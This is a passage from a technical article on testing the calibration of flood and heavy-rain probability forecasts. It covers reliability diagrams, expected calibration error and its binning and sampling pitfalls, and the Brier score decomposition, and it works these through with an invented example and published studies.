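Usually nobody knows ρ, but resampling by storm can allow for it. The analyst draws storms at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original record. Every forecast from a chosen storm comes with it. The analyst recalculates the observed frequency and repeats the process thousands of times. Suppose the four storms brought five, three, one and no floods, which makes nine. Resampling the 20 forecasts one at a time gives a 95% range of 25% to 65% for the flood frequency, which excludes 70%. Resampling the storms gives 10% to 80%, which includes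 it. (Four storms are too few for either end of that range to be dependable, and a careful analyst would probably decline to give a range at all.)

This method gives a confidence interval, which is centred on the observed frequency and estimates where the true frequency could be. A consistency bar is centred near the diagonal and shows the range of observed frequencies that calibrated forecasts could produce. Both are useful, but a reader has to know which one is on the graph.

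Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, adapted consistency bars to outcomes that are correlated over time. They studied forecasts that give probabilities across the whole range of possible values of a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind power. In their simulations, bars that ignored the correlation covered the true variation less well. They thought independence might be an acceptable assumption for yes-or-no events, because forecasts of a given probability may be scattered thinly and randomly over the record. That is plausible for a 10% chance of rain but much less so for a 70% chance of flooding, because high flood probabilities tend to come on consecutive days and in neighbouring places.

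### A diagram without a choice of bins

Two analysts with the same forecasts and the same floods can draw different diagrams if they choose different bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, demonstrated this with 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. Using nine, ten or eleven bins of equal width produced very different curves, one with a sharp upward spike. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts do not reliably solve the problem, because many forecasts can share the same value at a boundary.

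Their solution uses isotonic regression, a method that fits a curve which may rise or stay level but never fall. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Put the forecasts in order of probability and calculate the observed frequency for each distinct value.
2. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, merge the two groups and calculate their joint frequency.
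3. Repeat until the frequencies no longer fall anywhere.

The frequencies in the invented example already rise, from 2% to 10%, 24%, 45% and 60%, so the method merges no groups and the diagram keeps its five points. If only two floods had followed the five 90% forecasts, their frequency would have been 40%, below the 45% for the 70% forecasts. The method would then have merged the two groups into one with 11 floods in 25 forecasts, and the curve would have been level at 44% from 70% to 90%. Each level stretch is in effect a bin whose edges come from the data.

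In the reliability diagram for ECMWF's 52-member ensemble at Niamey, the curve has two long flat stretches. Rain followed about 12.5% of the forecasts between 17% and 38%, and about 48% of those between 40% and 81%. Within each range, rain was no more frequent after higher forecasts than after lower ones. The data cover only 92 days, so this could be a weakness of the ensemble or just the result of too few cases.

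The method assumes that floods do not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. This is reasonable for almost any forecast worth testing, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that practitioners routinely dismiss dips in the curve as artefacts. Under that assumption, no other set of bins would give better corrected probabilities for the same data. The fitted curve can also be used to correct future forecasts. Their software adds consistency or confidence bands, but the calculation treats the forecasts as independent or at least interchangeable. Several floods caused by one storm are not independent, and removing the choice of bins doesn't change that.

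They also found that halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts when a forecaster uses a few fixed probabilities, compared with about eight times as many when almost every forecast has a different value. This is a small reason to issue flood probabilities in round numbers. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the diagram to other kinds of forecasts, such as a forecast of average rainfall. Its consistency bands are pointwise, meaning they cover one forecast value at a time, so a long curve may leave the band somewhere by chance.

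### Heavy rain and radar echoes

Radar Maxima has one of the clearer published reliability diagrams for a forecast closely related to flooding. The forecast uses a 20-member weather ensemble to estimate the chance that hourly rain will exceed a threshold over at least about 5% of the area within 40 km of a place. Hess tested three-hour forecasts with a threshold of 5 mm an hour at 399 German weather stations throughout 2024.

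Forecasts above 5% were too high and those below 5% were too low, so the curve was flatter than the diagonal. The two errors cancelled out, so comparing the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event would not have revealed them. Radar Maxima was still more reliable than the raw ensemble's forecasts for single points, which were much too high and had almost no skill compared with the base rate.

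Hess also plotted a product that gives the chance of heavy rain anywhere in a box 22 km across. Its probabilities looked far too high, mostly because the test compared them with rain gauges, each of which measures a single point in the box. Heavy rain is more likely somewhere in the box than at any one point, so the diagram would be poor grounds for correcting the forecast.

The threshold of 5 mm an hour is low for a flood forecast because heavier rain is too rare to test in a year. Rain of 5 mm an hour over 5% of the 40 km circle around a given station happens about every 11 days, whereas 25 mm an hour happens about once in four years. Adding stations helps less than it seems to, because each circle contains about five of them and one storm can count at all five. Hess resamples the data to add bootstrap bars to the diagram. If the resampling treats neighbouring stations as independent, the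 bars will be too narrow.

Machine-learning storm forecasts have similar problems. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduced StormScope, an AI model that learns from satellite, radar and lightning data. The paper used reliability diagrams, drawn from 929 forecasts of up to three hours ahead, to compare StormScope with the Warn-on-Forecast System, a US numerical model. Both overestimated the probability of strong radar echoes, but StormScope was closer to the diagonal at every probability. It was also closer than NowcastNet, another AI model.

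The paper calls StormScope well calibrated. That is fair in comparison with the alternatives, but generous for a curve that lies below the diagonal. The 929 forecasts came from only about 60 days, which meteorologists had chosen for their severe-weather potential, so the number of independent cases is much closer to 60. For the strongest echoes, which indicate very heavy rain or hail, the curve stops before it reaches a forecast of 40%, because most of the ensemble members seldom predicted one together. The test therefore provides no evidence about the reliability of a 70% forecast of the most dangerous storms. It also evaluated forecasts of radar echoes rather than floods, and a storm that produces a strong echo over dry, sandy ground may cause no flood.

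### Flood maps

Two studies include reliability diagrams for flood maps that give each small square, or cell, a probability of being under water. The tester groups cells with similar probabilities and calculates what share of each group flooded. If 15% of the cells with a forecast of 10–20% flooded, that group is calibrated.

*Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* tests an AI model of the Des Plaines River near Chicago. The model forecasts water depth on a 30-metre grid for four days, and a cell counts as flooded if the water is deeper than 15 cm. The researchers withheld six of their 113 storms from training and made 20-member forecasts for six densely populated areas. They compared three versions of the model: one guided by a coarse physical simulation of the flood on a 100-metre grid, one guided by a simulation on a 150-metre grid,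 and one with no guidance.

The curves for the 100-metre version and the unguided version were below the diagonal over most of the range, so their probabilities were too high. The 150-metre version came closest to the diagonal. Comparing the true depth with the ensemble members helps explain the difference. In a calibrated 20-member ensemble, the true depth should be lower than every member about 5% of the time, and higher than every member equally often. It was lower than every member in 33% of wet cells in the 100-metre version, whose forecasts were too wet, and higher than every member in 31% of them in the 150-metre version, whose forecasts were too dry. Forecast depths can therefore be clearly biased even when the curve for one depth threshold is near the diagonal.

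The researchers advise against reading the model's probabilities as calibrated frequencies, and the test's design supports their caution. The "true" floods were simulated by a detailed physical model, so the diagrams show how well one model reproduces another. Both models also used observed rainfall, which removes rainfall forecast error, often the largest source of error in a real forecast. Each area has 262,144 cells, so six areas, six storms and four days could give up to 38 million cell forecasts. But these come from only six storms, and resampling by storm would probably leave wide intervals around the curves.

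*Assessing the reliability of probabilistic flood inundation model predictions* (Stephens and Bates, 2015) used a single real flood, on the River Derwent at Cockermouth in north-west England in November 2009. The event had an estimated chance of less than one in 1,000 per year. Stephens and Bates ran a flood model 300 times with different values for the friction of the river bed and floodplain. They weighted the runs by how well each matched 177 debris marks left at the flood's peak, and combined them into a probability map. Then they compared the map with aerial photographs taken while the water was falling.

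The result depended heavily on the method used to weight the runs. One method used each run's overall error in water level and gave probabilities that were too high. A second method weighted each run by the number of individual marks it matched better than any other run, and its points lay close to the diagonal. The mean squared gap between forecast and frequency was 0.0161 for the first method and 0.0070 for the second, which correspond to typical gaps of about 13 and 8 percentage points. These scores left out cells with a forecast of 0%, because there were so many that they would have dominated the scores. As a result, a cell that flooded despite a 0% forecast did not count against the map.

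Stephens and Bates acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. If a cell with a 50% forecast floods, the next cell probably has a similar forecast and floods too. Opposite errors in two halves of a map can also cancel out and produce a good result. They therefore tried a second test, which checked where the observed water levels fell within the range predicted at each place. The same weighting method came out best in both tests, but the worst method differed. They also estimated that a different method would have come out best if the true river flows had been 10% lower than the ones they fed into the model.

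The study is useful evidence that a flood map can look convincing even when its probabilities are too high. It can't establish how often floods follow a 70% forecast on the Derwent, because the map was reconstructed afterwards from measured flows and a single flood leaves no other events to resample.

### Global river forecasts

The published evidence on the large operational systems covers different things, and some of it doesn't address calibration. The Global Flood Awareness System compares its forecasts with 5-year and 20-year river levels that also come from a model, so its probabilities can be wrong even if the ensemble's spread is right. If the forecasts are wetter than the simulated history used to set the 20-year level, they will exceed that level too often.

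*Using ensemble reforecasts to generate flood thresholds for improved global flood forecasting* (2020) derives flood thresholds from reforecasts, which are forecasts that the current system makes for past dates. The usual method takes thresholds from a reconstruction of past river flows and uses the same ones for every lead time. Thresholds based on reforecasts reflect the model's biases, including any drift as the lead time grows. The researchers tested reliability at several severity levels and lead times, and concluded that the new thresholds can improve it. They also found that the choice of data could change the thresholds enormously. A reliability diagram for this system is therefore specific to one set of thresholds and one version of the model.

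Taccari and colleagues' August 2026 summary of results for AIFL, ECMWF's AI model of global river flow, covers only accuracy. They tested the model on about 2,000 river basins from 2021 to 2024. Its median score was 0.66 on a scale that combines correlation, bias and variability, where 1 is perfect. The median ratio of predicted to observed flow was 1.00, but a model can get the total volume of water right and still underestimate the peaks. AIFL missed some floods, especially the rarest.

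Taccari and colleagues describe AIFL's flood alerts as highly reliable because none was a false alarm in their test, for floods up to the 50-year level. This is a different meaning of "reliable" from the one in a reliability diagram. The absence of false alarms doesn't show how likely a flood is when there is no alert. Without probabilistic forecasts from AIFL, a reliability diagram can't be drawn for it. They also compared AIFL with Google's global flood model at more than 1,200 river gauges, and AIFL did as well or better at 43% of them. This comparison also measured accuracy, so it provides no evidence that a 70% flood probability from Google is calibrated.

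## Computing expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows where forecasts are miscalibrated, but two diagrams are hard to rank by eye. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a diagram to one number, the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. ECE is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because its value depends on the choice of bins and is usually above zero even for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

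### The formula for a yes-or-no event

For an event such as a flood, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|.

N is the total number of forecasts, and n_b is the number in bin b. For that bin, p_b is the average forecast probability and o_b is the share of forecasts that were followed by a flood. The vertical bars give the absolute value of the difference between p_b and o_b, and Σ sums the results over all the bins. Machine-learning papers usually credit the formula to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), though the same three researchers had already published it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). Both papers use ten bins.

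The invented example of 1,000 forecasts and 41 floods needs only five bins, one for each probability.

| Forecast probability | Share of forecasts | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.900 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.025 | 24% | 0.06 | 0.0015 |
| 70% | 0.020 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.0050 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| All | 1 | 4.1% | | 0.0080 |

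An ECE of 0.008 means that the forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The forecasts add up to 49 floods per 1,000 days, but only 41 occurred. This excess of 8 per 1,000 equals the ECE because none of the forecasts were too low.

### The version for image classifiers

Many machine-learning papers use a different version of ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied networks that choose one of many possible labels for an image. Their version compares the probability of the top label, which they call the confidence, with how often that label is correct.

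Top-label ECE is a poor choice for floods. The top label is "no flood" whenever the flood probability is below 50%, so a 30% flood forecast becomes a 70% forecast of no flood and shares a bin with the 70% forecasts of a flood. In the invented example, 19 of the 25 "no flood" forecasts in that bin were correct, as were nine of the 20 "flood" forecasts. Together, 62% were correct, only 8 points below the stated 70%, but the gap for the flood forecasts alone was 25 points. Over all the forecasts, the top-label ECE is 0.005 instead of 0.008.

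In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) note that for yes-or-no problems, ECE should be calculated from the probability of the positive class (here, a flood) and the share of positive outcomes. Anyone who publishes an ECE for a flood model should say which version they used.

### How the bins change the answer

The invented forecaster uses only five probabilities, but most models can produce any value from 0% to 100%, so someone has to choose the bins.

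Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. Suppose 26 floods, instead of 18, had followed the 900 forecasts of 2%. Those forecasts would be slightly too low and the high ones would still be too high, giving an ECE of 0.016. But if all 1,000 forecasts went into a single bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency would both be 4.9%, and the ECE would be zero. Radar Maxima, the German heavy-rain forecast, had opposite errors like these.

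*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the forecasts alternate between 20 percentage points too low and 20 too high, 25 times over the range of probabilities. Even with unlimited data, ten bins would detect at most 40% of the squared error.

With equal-width bins, the high-probability bins usually contain very few flood forecasts. Some researchers therefore use bins with equal numbers of forecasts. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* does this for cancer-screening scores to avoid empty bins at the high end. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites evidence that equal-count bins also give less biased estimates. For rare floods, though, they can hide the forecasts that matter most by grouping them with much lower ones. Ten bins of 100 would put every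 invented forecast from 10% to 90% into one bin, and its average forecast of 31% and observed frequency of 23% would not show how often floods followed the 70% forecasts.

The other nine bins would contain only 2% forecasts. Identical forecasts should always stay in the same bin, because if the software split them at random, some bins would get no floods and others four. The resulting chance gaps between forecast and observed frequencies would raise the ECE to about 0.017 on average, twice the original value for the same forecasts and floods.

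There is no agreed number of bins. Lane describes 10, 15 and 20 as the usual choices and reports a test with 5,000 cases in which 14 worked best. Another rule takes the cube root of the sample size, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 forecasts and 20 for 8,000. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. This relies on the same assumption as isotonic regression, that floods don't become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Analysts should choose a rule before they see the results, or they may end up with the bins that make their forecasts look best.

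### Error from chance alone

Suppose a forecaster issues 20 perfectly calibrated forecasts of 70%. The expected number of floods is 14, but 12 or 16 would not be surprising, and either would give a gap of 10 percentage points. Because ECE ignores the direction of a gap, these chance errors can't cancel between bins. If outcomes are independent, the average gap is about 8 points for 20 such forecasts and about 2 points for 320. If the 20 forecasts came from the four five-day storms in the earlier example, the average gap would be about 15 points.

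Using more bins increases this bias, because each bin contains fewer forecasts. Chatterjee and Barber proved that for squared ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps instead of their sizes, the bias is no larger than the number of bins divided by the number of forecasts. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it is about a sixth of that ratio. With 1,000 such forecasts, ten bins would give the same score as a real gap of 4 points in every bin, and 50 bins would give the same score as a gap of 9 points.

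They also tested four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. With one bin for every 20 reviews, the estimates remained too high even in large samples, because the number of reviews per bin never grew. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but gave inconsistent results for the other two.

Lane points out that the ECE of a model with fixed calibration falls as the sample grows. A flood model tested on 300 days will therefore tend to have a higher ECE than an equally well-calibrated one tested on 3,000 days. Two ECEs are comparable only if they were computed from similar numbers of cases, preferably from the same days.

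### Why ECE can be impossible to estimate

Collecting more data removes the chance error if each forecast probability keeps recurring, but a model that gives 70.13% today may never give exactly 70.13% again. Strictly, ECE is the gap at each exact probability, averaged over forecasts, and the binned formula only approximates it. Both Rossellini et al. and Chatterjee and Barber explain that when forecasts take continuous values, no method can reliably estimate the exact quantity for every possible forecaster.

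Two imaginary rivers show why. A model's forecasts for both are all very close to 70%, and no value occurs twice. On the first river, the chance of a flood is 70% whatever the exact forecast, so the ECE is practically zero. On the second, the exact forecast determines the outcome. For example, a flood always follows 70.13% and never follows 70.14%. The values followed by floods make up 70% of the total and have no pattern. The true frequency at each value is therefore either 0% or 100%, so the ECE is about 0.42.

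The records from the two rivers would look the same, with floods after about 70% of forecasts and no repeated values, so any method would give the same answer for both on average. On the squared scale, the true calibration errors are 0 and 0.21, so that answer must be off by at least 0.105 for one of the rivers. Chatterjee and Barber give the general version of this limit as c(1 − c)/2, where c is a probability in the middle of an interval that the forecasts can cover. The limit does not shrink as the sample grows.

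Computing an ECE for continuous forecasts always requires an assumption about how flood frequency varies with the forecast, such as that it changes fairly smoothly. The record alone can't prove this, so the person reporting the ECE should state the assumption. The problem is less serious in practice than it sounds, because hydrologists wouldn't expect a river's flood frequency to jump erratically between nearby forecasts.

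A forecaster can avoid the problem by using a few fixed probabilities, such as the five in the invented example. Each value then recurs, and its observed frequency approaches the true one as independent cases accumulate. Rossellini and colleagues proved that a method can guarantee a low ECE under all conditions only if it mostly produces forecasts with a limited number of distinct values. (Their alternative, cutoff calibration error, checks ranges of probabilities instead.)

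An ECE computed from rounded forecasts doesn't apply to the unrounded ones, so the forecaster has to round the probabilities before issuing them. The fixed levels should be closer together near 0%. If the invented forecaster rounded everything to the nearest 10%, the 900 forecasts of 2% would become 0%, and the ECE would rise from 0.008 to 0.026.

### Debiased and newer estimators

Squared ECE is easier to correct for chance than ordinary ECE. A standard correction estimates how much each observed frequency varies by chance and subtracts that variance from the squared gap. For the invented forecasts, squared ECE is 0.0018, and the correction halves it to 0.0009. The correction assumes independent outcomes and can't recover errors that cancelled within a bin.

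Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator, rankECE, needs no bins. It works as follows:

1. Sort the forecasts by probability.
2. Subtract each forecast from its outcome, which is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each of these errors by the next one in the sorted list.
4. Add up the products and divide by the number of forecasts.

If two neighbouring forecasts of 70% have independent outcomes and the true flood frequency is 45%, each error (outcome minus forecast) averages −0.25. The product of the two errors averages 0.0625, which is the squared gap between forecast and frequency. If the forecasts are calibrated, the product averages zero. The method can badly underestimate squared ECE if the gap rises and falls many times across the range of probabilities, but such a pattern is unlikely for most flood models.

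The assumption that outcomes are independent is a bigger concern. Forecasts of 70% on consecutive days of one storm may be next to each other in the sorted list. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, the product of their errors averages about 0.126 even when the forecasts are calibrated, the same as a real gap of 35 points would produce. Rare events also make the estimate noisy. For 1,000 calibrated forecasts like the invented ones, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0017, nearly as large as the squared ECE of 0.0018 that the test is meant to detect.

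In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate ordinary ECE by testing whether a correction to the forecasts would move them in the right direction. They divide the record into five parts and test on each part a correction learned from the other four. If the correction lowers the 70% forecasts, each of those forecasts scores +0.70 when there is no flood and −0.30 when there is one. With floods 45% of the time, the average score is 0.25, which is the gap between 70% and 45%. If the correction raised the forecasts instead, the average score would be −0.25.

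V-ECE depends only on the direction of the correction, not its size. Because mistakes in direction can only lower the expected score, V-ECE is no higher than the true ECE on average. A clearly positive result is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a result near zero doesn't prove that the forecasts are calibrated.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on predictions from 176 yes-or-no classifiers. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true ECE. Most estimators that learned from the same data they were scored on overestimated ECE in 69–98% of tests, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. But ECE computed with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE, so the new method doesn't justify discarding every binned result.

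The benchmark used general-purpose datasets with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases, and many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, so it doesn't show how V-ECE would perform with 41 floods. Anyone who tries it on flood forecasts should keep each storm within one of the five parts. Otherwise, the correction can be fitted on the first day of a storm and tested on the second, which can make it look better than it would on a new storm.

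### What to report with an ECE

The most useful number to report with an ECE is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get with the same forecasts. Lane describes a method for estimating it, called consistency resampling. In its simplest form, the method uses the same simulations as consistency bars but calculates an ECE from each one, which gives an average and a range.

For the invented forecasts, the simulated scores average about 0.009, and about 95% of them would fall between 0.003 and 0.017. The forecaster's actual ECE of 0.008 is below that average and within that range, so it gives no evidence of miscalibration, even though nine floods after 20 forecasts of 70% is suspicious. The 2% and 10% forecasts happened to match their frequencies exactly, which offset the large gaps at higher probabilities.

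Squared ECE gives more weight to large gaps. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would average about 0.0006 and reach the observed 0.0018 only about 3% of the time. Lane also cites tests on synthetic data in which squared ECE missed fewer cases of miscalibration than ordinary ECE. Reporting both is worthwhile when high forecasts are rare.

An ECE also needs an interval, but the usual bootstrap biases that interval upward. Resampling the 1,000 invented days with replacement adds a second round of chance error, so the resampled ECEs average about 0.014 and mostly fall between 0.006 and 0.023, with the original 0.008 near the bottom of that range. Intervals for the gaps in individual bins don't have this bias. For either kind of interval, the analyst should resample whole storms if the days are not independent.

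The report should give the number of forecasts, floods and separate storms, the bin edges, and the rule used to choose them. If the forecasts cover several rivers, calculating ECE separately for each river prevents errors on one from cancelling errors on another. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* similarly calculates calibration for each held-out group of images and averages the results.

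For the invented forecaster, a short report could read: "The ECE for flood probability is 0.008, based on 1,000 daily forecasts and 41 floods, with one bin for each of the five stated probabilities. The bootstrap range is 0.006–0.023 and is biased upwards. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an average ECE of 0.009, with a 95% range of 0.003–0.017. Both ranges treat days as independent."

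## What a low expected calibration error can hide

Even if the invented forecaster's ECE of 0.008 were exact, with no error from binning or chance, it would only mean that forecasts differ from observed frequencies by 0.8 percentage points on average. Floods would still follow only 45% of the 70% forecasts, a gap of 25 points. An official deciding whether to evacuate on a 70% forecast needs to know about that 25-point gap, which no one can calculate from the ECE.

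### Dry days dominate the average

The ECE is low because 900 of the 1,000 invented forecasts are 2% forecasts, which match their observed frequency exactly. The 70% forecasts are only 2% of the total, so their 25-point gap adds just 0.005 to the ECE. If the record also included 1,000 dry-season days with forecasts of 0% and no floods, the ECE would halve to 0.004, even though the forecasts that mattered would be just as wrong.

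One remedy is to give every bin the same weight. The five gaps in the invented example are 0, 0, 6, 25 and 30 points, so their plain average is 12.2. Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025), in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, weight bins this way when they test a neural network that forecasts rain up to four hours ahead, because rain is rare and dry cases could otherwise dominate the score. They also average over a series of rainfall thresholds, because a road crew may need to know the chance of 10 mm as well as 1 mm. Before any correction, their network's average gap was 7.9 points, and its probabilities were generally too high.

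Equal weights make the score noisier, because a bin with five forecasts counts as much as a bin with 900. If floods had followed four of the five invented 90% forecasts instead of three, the equal-weight score would have dropped from 12.2 points to 8.2, while the ordinary ECE would have changed by only 0.1 points. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would average about 6 points on the equal-weight score by chance alone, but they would reach 12.2 only 1% or 2% of the time, so here the score does detect the overforecasting that the ordinary ECE missed. Kurki and colleagues could use 20 bins because they had 47,000 test maps, each with 4,096 grid squares, and few flood records are anywhere near that size.

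The equal-weight score also depends heavily on how many bins cover the low forecasts. If the invented forecaster had split the 2% forecasts into calibrated forecasts of 1%, 2% and 3%, there would be seven bins and the score would fall to 8.7 points. For a flood system, reporting the gap for high forecasts separately is simpler.

### Direction and sharpness

ECE ignores the direction of an error. If floods had followed 19 of the 20 invented forecasts of 70%, instead of 9, the gap would still be 25 points and would add the same amount to the ECE. But the two errors call for opposite responses. People prepare too often if floods follow only 45% of the 70% forecasts, but if floods follow 95% of them, anyone who waits for an 80% forecast before moving is waiting too long.

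Lane lists a simple measure of whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, the ratio of expected to observed events. For the invented forecasts this is 49/41, or 1.2, which indicates overforecasting. Because the ratio compares totals, overforecasting in some bins can cancel underforecasting in others, so it is better to report each bin's gap with a plus or minus sign.

ECE also doesn't measure sharpness or resolution, so the constant forecast of 4.1% scores zero, which is better than the invented forecaster's 0.008. ECE doesn't show how many floods the invented forecaster failed to anticipate, either. Of the 41 floods, 29 came on days when the forecast was 30% or lower, including 18 when it was 2%. The 2% forecasts are calibrated, so those 18 floods add nothing to the ECE, but they would matter a great deal to an emergency manager who wants to know how many floods will come without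 a high forecast.

### Errors that cancel between groups

In another invented case, a forecaster issues 100 forecasts of 70%, half in winter and half in summer.

| Season | Forecasts of 70% | Floods that followed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Summer | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Both | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The pooled ECE is zero, but the forecasts are 20 points too low in winter and 20 points too high in summer. Every forecast is issued in one season or the other, so every user is worse informed than the ECE suggests. The same thing can happen if a model's probabilities are too extreme five days ahead and not extreme enough one day ahead, or if its errors differ between mountain and lowland rivers. When flood sizes are pooled, probabilities that are too high for minor floods can also mask probabilities that are too low for major floods, which do most of the damage.

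Splitting a record into groups never lowers the average ECE if the bins stay the same, and some of any increase will be due to chance. For ten calibrated forecasts of 70%, the observed frequency differs from 70% by 11 points on average, so dividing the 20 invented forecasts by season would produce large gaps even if calibration didn't vary by season. Choosing a few groups in advance, for physical reasons such as snowmelt or summer thunderstorms, is better than trying every possible split.

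Lane describes the grouping diagram, a variant of the reliability diagram that automates the search for the split. For each bin, it plots the observed frequencies of the two groups of cases that differ most. The search requires the model's input data as well as its forecasts. It will find a difference even in perfectly calibrated forecasts, so any split it suggests needs checking on floods not used in the search.

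### Low ECE on a map of flood water

*Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) tests five neural networks that give each 10-metre square of a satellite image a probability of being water. The networks map water that is already visible rather than forecast it, but the calibration test is the same. On 90 test images from ten floods, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.002 to 0.014, which looks excellent.

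Squares within two pixels of a boundary between water and land made up only 7.1% of the test area but contained 68–76% of the networks' errors. The most accurate network, a standard design called U-Net, misclassified 17.8% of these boundary squares and 0.63% of the others. Most of a satellite image is obviously land or water, and these easy squares keep the ECE low, just as dry days do in a forecast record. Someone using the map to see whether floodwater has reached a particular street probably needs to know where the water's edge is.

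However, even well-calibrated probabilities produce classification errors, since 40% of the squares with a 60% probability of water should turn out to be dry. For one network, 71% of the errors were in uncertain squares, those with a probability between about 11% and 89%, which made up 5.5% of the test area. The study shows that a low ECE can coexist with many local mistakes, but it doesn't establish that the probabilities at the water's edge were miscalibrated, which would take a separate reliability diagram for boundary squares.

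The results for unfamiliar floods are stronger evidence about calibration. The network with the lowest ECE on the ten familiar floods (0.002) had the highest (0.036) on a flood in Bolivia that was absent from its training data. U-Net went from the highest ECE to the lowest, although its ECE rose only from 0.014 to 0.015. When Farajpoor and Narimani then left out each of the 11 floods in turn, U-Net had the highest average ECE of the four networks they tested this way. A buyer who chose a network by its pooled ECE on familiar floods could easily have picked the wrong one for the next flood.

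### What a low ECE guarantees

ECE does bear on decisions. Suppose someone takes the forecasts at face value and acts whenever the flood probability reaches a threshold τ. Rossellini and colleagues assign a loss of τ to a false alarm and 1 − τ to a missed flood, which makes τ the right threshold for calibrated forecasts. They prove that, for every τ, this person's average loss exceeds that of the best possible use of the same forecasts by at most the ECE.

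Taking a forecast at face value leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the observed frequency. The expected cost of that mistake is the distance from the threshold to the observed frequency, which cannot exceed the distance from the forecast to the observed frequency. The ECE is the average of this second distance over all forecasts, so the average expected cost of these mistakes cannot exceed the ECE.

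For the invented forecasts, the extra cost is highest at a threshold of 70%, where it is 0.0055, below the ECE of 0.008. At 50% it is 0.001, and at 10% it is zero, because every forecast of 10% or more had an observed frequency of at least 10%. The ECE can greatly overstate the harm to a particular user. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which rain follows 20% of the 40% forecasts and 80% of the 60% forecasts. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would change none of their decisions.

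Hu and Wu consider every decision whose payoffs range from 0 to 1, including those with more than two options, and find that the worst loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. The factor of two arises because a false alarm and a miss can each lose 1 on their scale, whereas the two losses add up to 1 on Rossellini and colleagues' scale. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) omits the factor of two from the upper limit, but in one of its examples the ECE is about 0.50 and a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses 1, about twice the ECE.

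The guarantee can still be weak for a rare event. With a threshold of 70% and the invented record, never acting would cost 0.3 for each of the 41 floods, or 0.0123 per day. Acting on the forecasts at face value costs 0.0178 per day, because 13 false alarms at 0.7 each outweigh the 0.3 saved on each of the 12 floods caught. This user would do better to ignore the forecasts, even though their ECE is less than one percentage point. The extra 0.0055 is within the guarantee, but it is 45% of the cost of never acting. On a river that floods on 0.5% of days, acting at face value on forecasts with an ECE of 0.005 could cost more than twice as much as ignoring them.

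An ECE needs to be compared with the event's base rate. An ECE of 0.008 would be reassuring for an event that happens on half of all days, but much less reassuring for one that happens on 4% of days.

The guarantee also applies to the true ECE, which nobody can estimate reliably when forecasts take continuous values. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove more generally that no measure can both limit the loss for every decision based on the exact forecasts and shrink to zero as a sample of calibrated forecasts grows. They propose changing how people use the forecasts. If everyone rounds a forecast down to one of a fixed set of levels and acts on the rounded number, the loss on Hu and Wu's scale is at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. With levels ten percentage points apart, a forecast of 78% would count as 70%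 in both the test and the decision. A flood service could make this easy by publishing only the rounded numbers.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if there is a flood and 0.49 if there isn't. Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalizes a constant forecast for failing to separate dangerous days from safe ones, because it splits into three parts:

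Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts. It is not the ECE multiplied by itself: here it is 0.0018, whereas 0.008 squared is 0.000064. Confusingly, a high value is bad.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between the observed frequency for each forecast probability and the base rate. A high value is good.
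- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends on the river and not on the forecaster.

The skill score compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate. In the following table, the "corrected" forecaster is the invented forecaster with each probability replaced by its observed frequency, a correction that is possible only in hindsight.

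| | Invented forecaster | Always 4.1% | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0018 | 0 | 0 |
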